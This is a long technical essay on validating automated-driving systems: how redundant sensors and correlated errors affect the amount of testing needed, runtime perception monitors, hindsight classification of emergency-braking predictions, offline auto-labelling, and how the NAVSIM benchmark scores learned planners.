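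Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated how much test driving such a vote could save. They assumed three identical sensors and counted a failure whenever at least two of them made a safety-relevant error in the same measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. If the errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives

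P(at least two fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is one sensor's probability of an error per cycle.

The beta-binomial version allows for dependence. It lets the error probability vary from cycle to cycle but gives all three sensors the same value at any one time. In clear conditions the value is close to zero for all of them, and during a gust of rain it is high for all of them. A beta distribution describes the variation, and its two parameters follow from the average error probability p and the correlation ρ:

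θ₁ = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and θ₂ = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The target in their example is less than one error per 10 million hours, with 95 percent probability. A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of error-free driving. (The zero-collision formula from the first section would give 30 million hours. The difference comes from the Bayesian prior, the starting assumption about the error rate.) With three independent sensors, each is allowed one error every 20 hours, and 40 hours of error-free driving would be enough.

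Forty hours is not enough to justify releasing a car, and Berk and colleagues warn against assuming independence lightly. The figure rises from 40 to 5,900 hours at a correlation of 0.0001. Their beta-binomial formula gives about 570,000 hours at a correlation of 0.01 and 5 million at 0.1.

The result under independence also depends on how close together two failures must be to count as simultaneous. In the 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues use a window of 0.5 seconds, because the software usually waits several cycles before it accepts a detection. With that window, the 40 hours would become about 120.

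According to the overview, sensors can also be effectively out of action, as when a camera has too little light or dirt covers a lidar. Suppose that three independent sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000. The two-out-of-three vote misses 3 in a million. If the lidar drops out and the vote still requires two reports, a miss by either remaining sensor loses the object, so the miss rate rises to 2 in 1,000. If the lidar is out for a fifth of the driving time, the average is 400 misses per million, more than 130 times the rate with three working sensors.

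The beta-binomial model assigns the same correlation to every pair of sensors, although two cameras probably share more weaknesses than a camera and a radar do. Berk and colleagues add that the model cannot represent certain extreme forms of dependence.

### Does redundancy make the testing affordable?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that perception is safer than a human driver. They started from the 2019 German rate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres and chose a range for each of the other assumptions. In the best case, the car must be ten times safer than a human, perception may cause half of the accepted risk, one frame every 10 metres is enough, and the required confidence is 95 percent. In the worst case, the human accident rate is ten times lower,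 the car must be 100 times safer than that, perception may cause a tenth of the accepted risk, a frame is needed every metre, and the required confidence is 99.99 percent.

| Perception system | Frames, best case | Frames, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two, independent | 52 million | 98.9 billion |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 494 trillion |
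| Three, independent | 1.54 million | 1.95 billion |
| Three, correlation 0.01 | 5.04 billion | 94.3 trillion |

For one system, labelling the frames would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Two independent systems cut the number of frames by a factor of almost 29,000. With a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 40. (The calculation for independent systems uses a failure probability per kilometre. With a probability per frame, the 52 million frames would shrink to 5.2 million, so this saving also depends on the choice of window.)

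Engineers then have to show that the correlation is low enough to get the full saving. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because showing that joint failures are rare requires looking for the same events that the direct test counts.

A looser limit takes less data to prove but is less useful. To show with 95 percent confidence that the check misses no more than 1 percent of the objects the learned channel misses, an engineer needs about 300 such objects, and the check must have found all of them. If the learned channel misses 1 object in 1,000, collecting them takes about 300,000 labelled objects. The result supports a joint miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the 1 in a million expected if the two missed objects independently.

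The engineer also has to identify the 300 misses using a third source, such as human labels. If the engineer uses the check instead, the sample will contain only misses that the check caught.

### How often do networks make the same mistake?

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations, though only on small image-recognition tasks. When they trained pairs of networks to read handwritten letters using the same images, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71. This means that when one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about 74 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if their errors had been independent.

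Different network designs or starting values barely changed the correlation. Separate training images lowered it more, but it was still 0.58. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it fell from about 0.73 to 0.65. Two detectors trained by different suppliers on their own data might therefore still make many of the same mistakes.

The networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were confident, with a correlation close to 1 in the groups of letters with the lowest uncertainty. Mislabelled letters could explain part of this, because two networks that both read such a letter correctly would both be counted as wrong. Even so, the result suggests that looking for low confidence is a poor way to find shared errors.

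The researchers then trained networks to avoid each other's errors. A mild version improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong version brought the correlation below 0.3, but did so by lowering average accuracy from over 91 percent to about 72 percent.

Different views of the same object worked better. Five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors, and the average correlation was about 0.25. By the paper's estimate, the lowest correlations in its experiments would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

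A camera, a radar and a lidar differ far more than five views of a digit do, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't directly apply to these sensors. Berk and colleagues expect only a weak dependence between sensors that work on different physical principles, but leave measuring it to future research. This is reasonable because darkness impairs a camera but hardly affects a radar. However, neither group measured the correlation between real camera, radar and lidar errors, and a "weak" correlation could be 0.1 or 0.0001. In the voting example above, a correlation of 0.1 would require 5 million hours of test driving, compared with 5,900 hours for 0.0001.

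### Redundancy in a safety case

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lets a developer translate one acceptance criterion into several validation targets, and the developer must justify that the chosen test methods are suitable. The developer can use redundancy in the safety case here by setting a separate, much weaker target for each channel.

Suppose a two-channel perception system is allowed to miss at most 1 relevant object in a million. Showing this directly at 95 percent confidence takes 3 million objects with none missed by both channels. If the channels miss objects independently, each may miss 1 in 1,000, and showing this for both takes about 7,400 objects in total. If their misses have a correlation of 0.01, the total rises to about 75,000. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 3.7 million, more than the direct test of both channels together requires.

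The justification for the weaker targets therefore has to include an analysis of independence. ISO 26262, the companion standard on malfunctions, includes dependent failure analysis, in which engineers look for single causes that could disable two elements and for failures that could spread from one to the other. For perception, they have to look beyond malfunctions, because fog, glare or a pedestrian hidden behind a van can make two channels fail even when every part works as designed. They also have to consider shared training data, labels, maps, clocks and power supplies.

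Mobileye, the driver-assistance company where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the RSS distance rule, is the best-known advocate of using redundancy to reduce testing. Its design has one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each is meant to be good enough to drive with on its own. Mobileye, which sells this design, calls it "True Redundancy" and argues that it can validate each system separately with far less data, since both would have to fail at once to cause an accident. Most other developers combine the sensors early, which may improve perception but leaves no two separate channels to test.

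The RSS paper makes a more careful version of the argument. It assumes only that joint failures are at most a modest factor more frequent than they would be under independence. In the correlation table above, that factor is 11 at a correlation of 0.01 and 101 at 0.1. The argument therefore works only if the factor is modest, and good engineering alone does not establish that it is.

Another objection is that the car needs a rule for disagreements. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false detections of both, and if it waits for both to agree, a miss by either one can cause a crash. Redundant perception also doesn't protect against errors outside perception. Berk and colleagues approximate the failure rate of the whole car as the sum of the rates for perception, planning and actuation, so a planner that drives badly despite a correct object list is as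 dangerous as before.

Separate channels are still useful. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both channels miss the same object a tenth as often as either one misses an object. But this tenfold improvement is much smaller than the thousandfold improvement calculated by multiplying their miss rates.

### Checking perception while the car drives

Comparing channels is also useful while the car is driving. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares the object lists of a learned camera system and a learned lidar system. The monitor calculates a zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, size and acceleration, then checks whether the two lists match within set limits inside that zone. If they don't, it marks perception as invalid, and the car can switch to a safer response.

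This is a sensible use of disagreement, and the zone keeps the monitor from reacting to a distant parked car. But both channels are neural networks, and if both miss a pedestrian, the lists match and the monitor reports no problem. The researchers also tested it only by driving a model car through a few laboratory scenarios and judging the results qualitatively, so there is no error rate.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a different approach, a monitor that needs only one perception system and learns which driving conditions tend to come with perception errors. The monitor groups similar conditions around an example, such as a clear day on a city street with a certain image contrast, and calculates how often perception was wrong in each group. This produces rules that a person can read, which the monitor uses in the car to predict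 whether perception is trustworthy under the current conditions. On recorded driving data, it improved safety more than the existing monitors it was compared with, while keeping the car available for use.

The monitor learns from labelled examples, so it cannot replace the labels. It also predicts unreliable conditions rather than finding particular missed objects, so a pedestrian in grey against a grey wall on a clear day would probably not trigger it. The readable groups could still be quite useful for the problem of dependence. An engineer could estimate miss rates separately for each group, as in the fog example, and remove the part of the correlation that comes from known conditions.

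The geometric lidar check in Bansal and colleagues' *Synergistic Simplex* is stronger in one respect because it shares no training data with the network, but fog can still affect both.

### Which disagreements matter

Like ordinary detection scores, these estimates do not measure danger. A threat metric can rank the 10 objects that the learned channel missed in the opening example by the danger they posed. If nine have an independent BTN below 0.1 and the tenth has a BTN of 0.87, the engineer can start with the recording of the tenth.

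Engineers can also use the metric to calculate the miss rate for dangerous objects alone. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 objects that the check found had an independent BTN above 0.5, and the learned channel missed one of them. Its miss rate for those objects is 0.5 percent, five times the overall figure. With only one miss, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent. Engineers would need a lot more driving data to tell whether perception is worse for dangerous objects.

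The check supplies no distance for the 100 objects that only the learned channel reported, so the engineer has to rank them by the production BTN. The 20 pedestrians whom neither channel reported cannot be ranked at all, because without a distance they have no threat value.

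## Can later driving data show that an earlier prediction was wrong?

A car travelling at 25 m/s reports a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead, which gives a BTN of 0.87. Nobody brakes, and 1.8 seconds later the car passes through the reported position without hitting anything, so the vehicle was never there. An engineer can establish this from the car's speed, its path and the fact that it did not crash, without a second perception system or a labelled recording.

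If the car had braked, the recording would be much less informative, because the absence of a crash would not show whether braking had prevented one. The log contains no collision whether the car stops 5 metres short of a real vehicle or a phantom.

### What would have happened without the intervention?

Test drivers take over when a situation looks dangerous, so they prevent many of the events that a safety count would include. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists all 18 contacts in 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a test driver on board and 65,000 miles without one. Waymo also simulated what its software would have done if the test driver had not taken over. This added another 29 contacts, 62 percent of the total, which a count of real contacts alone would have left out.

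The simulation runs the software that was driving at the time on the recorded sensor data, then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone's recorded position. An overlap does not necessarily mean there would have been a crash, because other people would have reacted to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the test driver sees that she isn't crossing and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind runs into it because its driver had no reason to brake when the data was recorded. Waymo therefore replaces that driver's recorded motion with a model of how people respond to a braking car.

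More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. But the models always respond to a given situation in the same way, while real reaction times vary. Because 29 of the 47 contacts came from simulation, assuming a slightly slower reaction could change the total. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulated outcomes as informative rather than definitive. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* describes an older method that uses later measurements to improve the recorded scene, then also simulates how surrounding traffic reacts.

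Silent testing removes interventions by the software under test. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops a version in which a human or an older automated system drives. The software receives the real sensor data, but its decisions are never sent to the brakes. If it predicts a collision with an object that isn't there, the car drives on through the object's supposed position. A human driver still brakes for real dangers, though. And once the software would have chosen a different path, a virtual car following that path would no longer be where the real sensors are, so Wang gives each virtual car a limited lifetime.

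### The Prediction Divergence Principle

Emergency braking has the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers need to know which interventions were false, and they usually ask people to watch the recordings and decide. *Towards a New Approach for Reducing the Safety Validation Effort* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing the system's prediction with what happened next, and called this the Prediction Divergence Principle. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) turned it into a rule for classifying emergency braking interventions.

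The rule treats a collision prediction as true if the car would have hit the object had the car not slowed down. It uses the path the car drove, the car's speed and acceleration at the moment of the prediction, the object's recorded track over the next few seconds, and the size of both. It moves a hypothetical car along the real car's path, holding the acceleration from the moment of the prediction constant to remove any later braking. The hypothetical car and the object's recorded track together form the "pseudo ground truth", a stand-in for the outcome that nobody could observe.

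A prediction is true if both of these conditions hold, and false otherwise:

smallest distance between hypothetical car and recorded object = 0

smallest distance between real car and recorded object > 0

The second condition covers recordings in which the real car and the object overlap. An overlap means either a real crash or a measurement error. The rule cannot distinguish the two, so it counts the prediction as false in both cases. Engineers have to document real crashes separately.

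Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 15 metres behind one at 5 m/s, and the system predicts a collision in 1.5 seconds. In one recording, the rear driver brakes and the lead car continues at 5 m/s. A hypothetical car that stayed at 15 m/s would have hit the lead car after 1.5 seconds, so the prediction was true. In another recording, the lead car turns into a driveway within 1.2 seconds. The hypothetical car would have passed behind it, so the prediction was false. The real cars don't collide in either recording. The table adds three harder cases.

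| What happened | Real car | Hypothetical car | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes, lead car carries on | Stays clear | Hits it | True | Yes |
| Lead car turns off in time | Stays clear | Stays clear | False | Yes |
| Driver swerves around the lead car | Stays clear | Swerves too, stays clear | False | No |
| Real crash, not documented separately | Hits it | Hits it | False | No |
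| Car brakes for a phantom that lasts until the predicted impact | Stays clear | Hits the phantom | True | No |

Betschinske and Peters want the rule to err only by calling true predictions false, because the opposite error would hide unnecessary braking. The swerve and the undocumented crash lead to the acceptable kind of error, but the phantom does not. The rule can also make the opposite error when a pedestrian steps into the road because the car has braked for her. Her recorded track crosses the path of the hypothetical car, so the rule counts the prediction as true, although she might have waited if the car had kept going. The method assumes that such reactions are unlikely within the few seconds it covers.

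The method has no learned components, but it depends on production perception because, in a field test, the object's track comes from the system under test. Betschinske and Peters state that this tracking must be consistent enough to judge the prediction, and they recommend additional monitors for serious perception errors. An engineer could remove this dependence by using tracks from an independent source, such as grouped lidar points.

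### How well does the rule work?

The test used a simple simulated braking system and drone recordings of 58,564 km of real driving. The system braked partially when TTC fell below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds, which produced 358 events. Betschinske and Peters dropped 108 in which a road user left the recording too early and 46 with suspected data errors. The rule classified 36 of the remaining 204 as true and 168 as false.

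The experiment's results can't be used to estimate how often production cars brake falsely. At intersections, the simulated system braked at least once every 3.6 km, which customers would not accept. The system received positions and speeds directly from the drone data, and the rule treated the same data as ground truth, so the experiment tested errors in predicting motion but not errors in perception. Of the 46 excluded events, 38 had overlapping objects in the recording, a kind of error that a real field test would have to handle.

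The paper gives no error rate, since nobody knows which collisions would have happened. Three people with a background in automotive engineering instead rated each event on a five-point scale. Before they saw the rule's result, their ratings differed from it by 0.31 points on average and from each other's by 0.40. After they saw it, the median rating supported 34 of the rule's 36 true results and 164 of its 168 false ones. The agreement is good, but seeing the result may have influenced the raters, and they watched top-down replays of the same boxes that the rule used.

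All three supported only 15 of the 36 true results. In 18 of the other 21, the driver could have avoided the collision by changing the car's acceleration by much less than 1 m/s². With 8 m/s² of braking available, that is a BTN below 0.13, so emergency braking was hardly necessary. Betschinske and Peters suggest also calculating the required acceleration or TTC for the hypothetical car to separate these cases from real emergencies. A retrospective threat metric would suit this purpose, though they point out that no established threshold exists.

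### Counting false predictions instead of false braking

Most collision predictions disappear before the car brakes. In the drone recordings of highway driving, the simulated system made numerous predictions over 35,961 km without braking once. A developer can use these more frequent events to estimate the rate of false braking, in a version of the trigger decomposition from ISO 21448:

rate of false braking = rate of false collision predictions × probability that one triggers braking

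Suppose the limit is one false braking per million km, at 95 percent confidence. A direct test requires 3 million km without a false braking. For the indirect test, engineers can split the 5 percent chance of error equally between the two factors, so each needs 97.5 percent confidence. They replay recordings from an older car through the current software, which makes 20,000 false predictions, 10 of which would have triggered braking. The best estimate of the probability that a false prediction triggers braking is 1 in 2,000, but at 97.5 percent confidence it could be as high as about 1 in 1,090. To stay within the limit, the new car can therefore make at most one false prediction per 920 km.

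To show this, the engineers can drive the new car for 20,000 km and allow up to 12 false predictions. If the car's true rate is one false prediction per 2,000 km, it has a 79 percent chance of passing. The direct test needs 150 times as much new driving. But if the older recordings also contain one false prediction per 2,000 km, collecting 20,000 false predictions takes 40 million km of driving. The saving comes entirely from data that the manufacturer already has and a newcomer lacks.

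The older data must also be representative. Betschinske and colleagues require evidence that the false predictions on the old recordings are equivalent to the new car's, but leave how to show this to future research. Suppose the new car has a different radar whose phantoms last longer, so that 1 in 500 false predictions triggers braking. At the permitted limit of one false prediction per 920 km, the car would brake falsely every 460,000 km, more than twice as often as allowed, and the test would not detect this.

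Labeling 20,000 predictions by hand is impractical, so this method needs something like the Prediction Divergence Principle to classify them automatically. Betschinske and Peters tested their principle only on predictions that had triggered braking. Whether it works as well on milder predictions is still unknown.

### Labelling a recording in both directions

Hindsight can also improve the object list. A car has to decide what is in front of it within a fraction of a second, but a company that labels the recording afterward can use larger, slower networks and look at what happened later. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out the other side, an offline system can fill in where she was while she was hidden.

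*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The system first tracks objects forwards in time, as a car would. A smoother then works backwards through the recording and corrects each position using later measurements. Next, the system fills gaps in the tracks, unless crossing a gap would have required an impossible acceleration. Finally, it removes ghosts by comparing each track with another network's labels for the lidar points inside it. For example, a track labelled as a car is probably not a car if it is full of points labelled as a wall.

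On KITTI, the complete system had 578 missed detections of cars, compared with 1,252 for the published tracker it builds on. Broken tracks fell from 391 to 61, mostly because of the backward pass. On Waymo's dataset, which has several types of road user, the improvement was much smaller. The share of missed objects fell from 18.0 to 17.4 percent, and DetZero, a learned offline system, missed 17.2 percent. Many of the missed objects are probably distant or mostly hidden, but a reference that misses about one object in six is still not equivalent to labelled ground truth.

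Ahuja and colleagues also tested the automatic labels by training a detector on them. With human labels for only 10 percent of the Waymo recordings, the detector scored 53.6 on a standard accuracy measure. Adding automatic labels from the forward tracker raised the score to 59.1, and adding the backward pass, which uses later data, raised it to 62.4. Human labels for all the recordings gave 67.4.

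Offline systems can locate the objects they find very accurately. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes with Point Cloud* (Li, Tong and Hong, 2026) describes a method that fits a detector's rough boxes to the lidar points without further training. Accuracy here is the volume that the fitted and true boxes share, divided by the total volume they cover. The fit raised this from 0.53 to 0.95 in an idealised simulation, and it reached about 0.80 in a more realistic one where the lidar sees only one side of each object. For a car 4.7 metres long, 0.80 could mean that the box is half a metre too far forward or back. At 45 metres and a closing speed of 25 m/s, that error changes BTN by only 0.01, so missing boxes matter far more than slightly misplaced ones.

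Li and colleagues also cite CTRL, an offline system from 2023 that surpassed the accuracy of human labellers on Waymo's dataset. However, human labels are an imperfect standard. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of six companies and four research institutes, found 18 recurring types of labelling error, including omitted edge cases, wrong classes and misplaced boxes.

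Human labels are also sometimes corrected versions of automatic ones. For *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), the annotator corrected the automatic labels against camera images. This saves a lot of work, but people who check existing boxes may overlook an object that has no box. Agreement between the two sets of labels is therefore weaker evidence than if the annotator had labelled from scratch.

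Offline labels are therefore more accurate than production perception, but they still depend on machine learning. The backward smoother and the acceleration test use ordinary physics, but they work on objects that a neural network detected. If that network has the same blind spots as production perception, smoothing does not help. Li and colleagues' method has the same limit because it needs a detector to supply the initial boxes.

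Hindsight doesn't require a learned tracker. Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021), in *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations*, used a conventional probabilistic tracker to judge which objects existed and a backward smoother to correct their positions and speeds. They then calculated inverse TTC (1 divided by TTC) in the corrected scene. If the detections also came from a source without learning, such as the geometric lidar method, this would give an independent threat metric that uses hindsight. The paper is probably the closest published work to what Gyllenhammar and colleagues' conjecture requires, although its safety assessment covered only one case.

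### Phantoms are easier to disprove than misses

A false detection places an object at a specific time and location, so later data can contradict it. The car may drive through that location without hitting anything, or the lidar may measure the road behind the supposed object. In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) tried silent testing with pedestrians crossing a road. They ran several virtual cars with different starting states and found unsafe scenarios, particularly ones prone to false detections.

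If perception never detects an object, an offline system working from the same detections cannot show that it was missed. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of a fleet, and production perception detects 970 on time, 25 late and 5 never. The offline system can extend the 25 late tracks backwards, because a pedestrian who suddenly appears 15 metres ahead must have been nearby a second earlier. It cannot recover the other 5, because they have no tracks to extend. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given". An engineer relying on the offline system would conclude that perception was late for 2.5 percent of pedestrians and missed none completely.

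A larger offline network might find some of the 5, if the company kept the raw sensor data and the network does not share the weaknesses of the production perception system. In silent testing, hard braking by the human driver while the object list is empty can also suggest a missed object. If the network and the driver both overlook a pedestrian, neither method will reveal the miss unless the car hits the pedestrian.

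This imbalance can also distort development, because a team that counts only false predictions can improve its score by making the system slower to predict a collision, even if the system then reacts too late to real ones. Uber's one-second delay would have looked like an improvement to anyone who counted only false braking.

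## How can a learned planner be checked from recorded driving?

A detector that misses a pedestrian standing in the road is wrong, but planning rarely has a single right answer. A car that comes up behind a parked delivery van can wait or move over and pass, and either may be fine. If the human driver in a recording passed the van and the planner would have waited, the difference does not show that the planner made a mistake.

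Researchers have often scored planners by how far their planned path lies from the one the human drove. This is an open-loop test, because it only compares the plan with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car and changes what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test for seven planners. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement. With only seven planners, that correlation could easily be chance.

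The planner also influences which situations the car gets into. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that an automated car may avoid the starting situation of a test scenario, which makes the test result irrelevant. For example, a planner that slows down early for the van may never face the emergency that engineers recorded with a faster one. If it instead follows too closely, it will get into emergencies that no recording contains.

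### Three ways to use a recording

Engineers can calculate threat metrics such as BTN or TTC for each moment of the automated car's actual drive, pick out the dangerous values (a high BTN or a low TTC) and work out who caused each one. The other road users' reactions are real, but they can hide the car's mistakes. If the car pulls out in front of a cyclist, who then brakes hard, the car's own BTN stays at zero because nothing is in its way. Engineers would have to calculate the cyclist's BTN as well. This method works only for software that has already driven. The number of dangerous values may also fall after an update because traffic was lighter, not because the software improved.

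Silent planning, a form of the silent testing described earlier, can check a planner before it drives. The car stores the planner's plans without following them. Engineers then move a virtual car along each plan, put the other road users where they were in the recording, and calculate the threat metric.

As in Waymo's simulated takeovers, the recorded road users were responding to the human driver, not the new planner. Suppose the human driver left a gap of 30 metres, and a car from the next lane moved into it. If the new planner had left only 10 metres, the other driver would probably have stayed in lane. In the replay, the other car moves over anyway and collides with the virtual one. A replay can also make a plan look safer than it is. A pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the human driver was going fast, but she might have stepped out in front of a slower car.

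Each silent plan also starts from wherever the human driver put the car, so small errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next. In a 3.5-metre lane, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. A planner that drifts left by 0.2 metres per second is still just inside the lane after four seconds, and its next silent plan starts from the centre again, where the human driver has kept the car. If the planner were driving, the car would cross the line in the fifth second.

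A closed-loop simulation that starts from a recorded scene lets such errors build up. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, the planner drives through it, and the simulator renders camera images from each new position. A traffic model or a script moves the other road users, so the result depends on how realistic the traffic and the images are. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on HUGSim, which has 436 such scenarios. In some of the hardest ones, other vehicles hit the car whatever it does. The planner, which waits for oncoming vehicles, scored 0.162 out of 1 in this group, while a policy that accelerated straight ahead without reacting to anything scored 0.227.

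### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that works much like silent planning and is built from 120 hours of recorded human driving. The planner receives camera images, optional lidar data, the car's own motion and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight, and it returns one path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while other road users follow their recorded paths. The planner cannot revise its plan, so *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score does not measure performance on longer drives in which others react.

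The score for each scene, called the PDM score or PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress compared with that of a rule-based planner that knows the true position of every road user, and C is comfort.

Time to collision (TTC) is the only threat metric in the formula. At each step, the simulator computes it by projecting the car forward at constant speed and heading. The TTC term is 0 if TTC falls below a set limit at any point in the four seconds, and 1 otherwise. The positions come from the dataset's annotations, so errors in the planner's perception do not affect the metric.

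A plan that is comfortable, avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes 80 percent of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, or 0.50 if TTC falls below the limit. A plan that makes full progress with a TTC below the limit scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a plan that stays safe but makes no progress.

Most driving is too easy to reveal differences between planners. On the full dataset, a car that simply keeps its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed scenes in which this policy scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. In the remaining scenes, the policy scores about 21 and the human 94.8. These scenes are better for comparing planners, but the share of them with a low time-to-collision (TTC) is a poor guide to how often a car would get that close to a collision in ordinary traffic.

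### Adding a second stage

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, address the problem that silent plans always start from the human's position. They rendered camera images in advance from positions around the place the human reached after four seconds. These positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways and 5 metres apart along the road. The planner first plans from the real images, and the simulator follows that plan. The planner then plans again from each rendered position. Other vehicles follow a simple distance-keeping rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, so they brake for the car. Pedestrians follow their recorded paths.

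The extended score, EPDMS, also checks driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC) and lane keeping (LK), and it has two comfort terms (HC and EC). *SimWAM* (2026) writes it out as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The weight of TTC in the average falls from 42 to 31 percent. The score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A planner is therefore not penalized for crossing the line to get around an obstacle, but it is also not penalized for repeating a human mistake.

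Each rendered position counts according to its distance r from the end of the first plan:

weight = exp(−r² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

If r is in metres, a position 0.5 metres away gets 29 percent of the weight of an exact match, and one a metre away gets 0.7 percent. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, so the second-stage score usually depends almost entirely on the nearest position, even if it is a couple of metres off. The final score is the product of the two stages, so a planner with 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54. Multiplying the scores partly explains why they are so much lower on navhard, the two-stage test set, than on the original test set, navtest.

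The rendered images seem good enough for this purpose. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the real first-stage views and 61.0 on rendered copies of them. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions, so most of the drop came from being in an unfamiliar place.

### Does the score agree with closed-loop driving?

Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, and compared their scores with those from a reduced version of EPDMS. The correlation was 0.89 when the EPDMS test used two stages and 0.83 when it used one. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 for the closed-loop run.

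This is useful to developers, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. According to Dauner and colleagues, PDMS is a reimplementation of nuPlan's own closed-loop score. The two scores therefore use similar formulas, and a flaw they share would not lower the correlation. The 83 planners also received the true position of every road user instead of camera images. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving on real roads.

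Bench2Drive is a more independent comparison because it has its own simulator and formula, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score across eight planners. The correlations of individual PDMS terms with the driving score were 0.83 for progress, 0.59 for TTC and 0.45 for collisions. With only eight planners, the TTC and collision correlations could be due to chance.

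One planner, SafeDrive, accounts for much of the weak correlation between TTC and driving score. It had the best TTC score of the eight planners but only the fifth-best driving score, and without it the correlation rises to 0.79. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. They may be right, but they also say that the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

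*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five planners that know everyone's true position and found that they ranked in the same order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but with very different levels of performance. Diffusion Planner scored 87.5 on NAVSIM but averaged only 26 percent across Bench2Drive's tests of driving ability. PDMS, NAVSIM's score, is therefore decent evidence of which planner is better but poor evidence that any of them is safe. It can also understate an improvement. In *DriveMind* (2026), a method for tracking uncertain beliefs about the scene added 2.8 points on NAVSIM and helped much more in Bench2Drive, where a premature decision affects the rest of the drive.

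### A planner that outscores the human driver

In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues reported 95.5 on navtest and 59.4 on navhard, the highest published scores for a planner that works from sensor data. The previous best, DriveZero-Scale, scored 95.3 and 57.1. In March 2026, the best such planner on the navhard leaderboard had 54.5. Small differences in scores mean little, because *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that navhard scores vary by about a point between runs and by up to two points between stages of the same training run.

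The new planner also scored higher than the human drivers on navtest, 95.5 to 94.8, even though its TTC fell below the limit in 7.8 percent of scenes and the humans' never did. To reach that score, it must have averaged at least 97 percent on progress, compared with 87.5 percent for the humans.

The humans' perfect TTC record is also misleading, because the benchmark excludes every scene in which the human driver's TTC fell below the limit. Such a scene can score at most 58, and the benchmark keeps only scenes in which the human scored at least 80.

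DriveZero-Scale, the runner-up, scored 0.2 points less overall, but its TTC fell below the limit in only 2.7 percent of scenes. Someone choosing between the two for safety would probably prefer it, so the TTC term is worth reading separately from the total.

### When a planner has trained on the test

Many recent planners learn from the same quantities that the benchmark measures:

- Xiong and colleagues' training method generates 16 plans per scene and teaches the planner to imitate the one with the best combination of collision avoidance, TTC and progress.
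- Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, trained networks to predict the benchmark's sub-scores and used them to choose between paths. Together with a component that keeps successive plans consistent, this raised an existing planner's navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8.
- *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on the components of PDMS.
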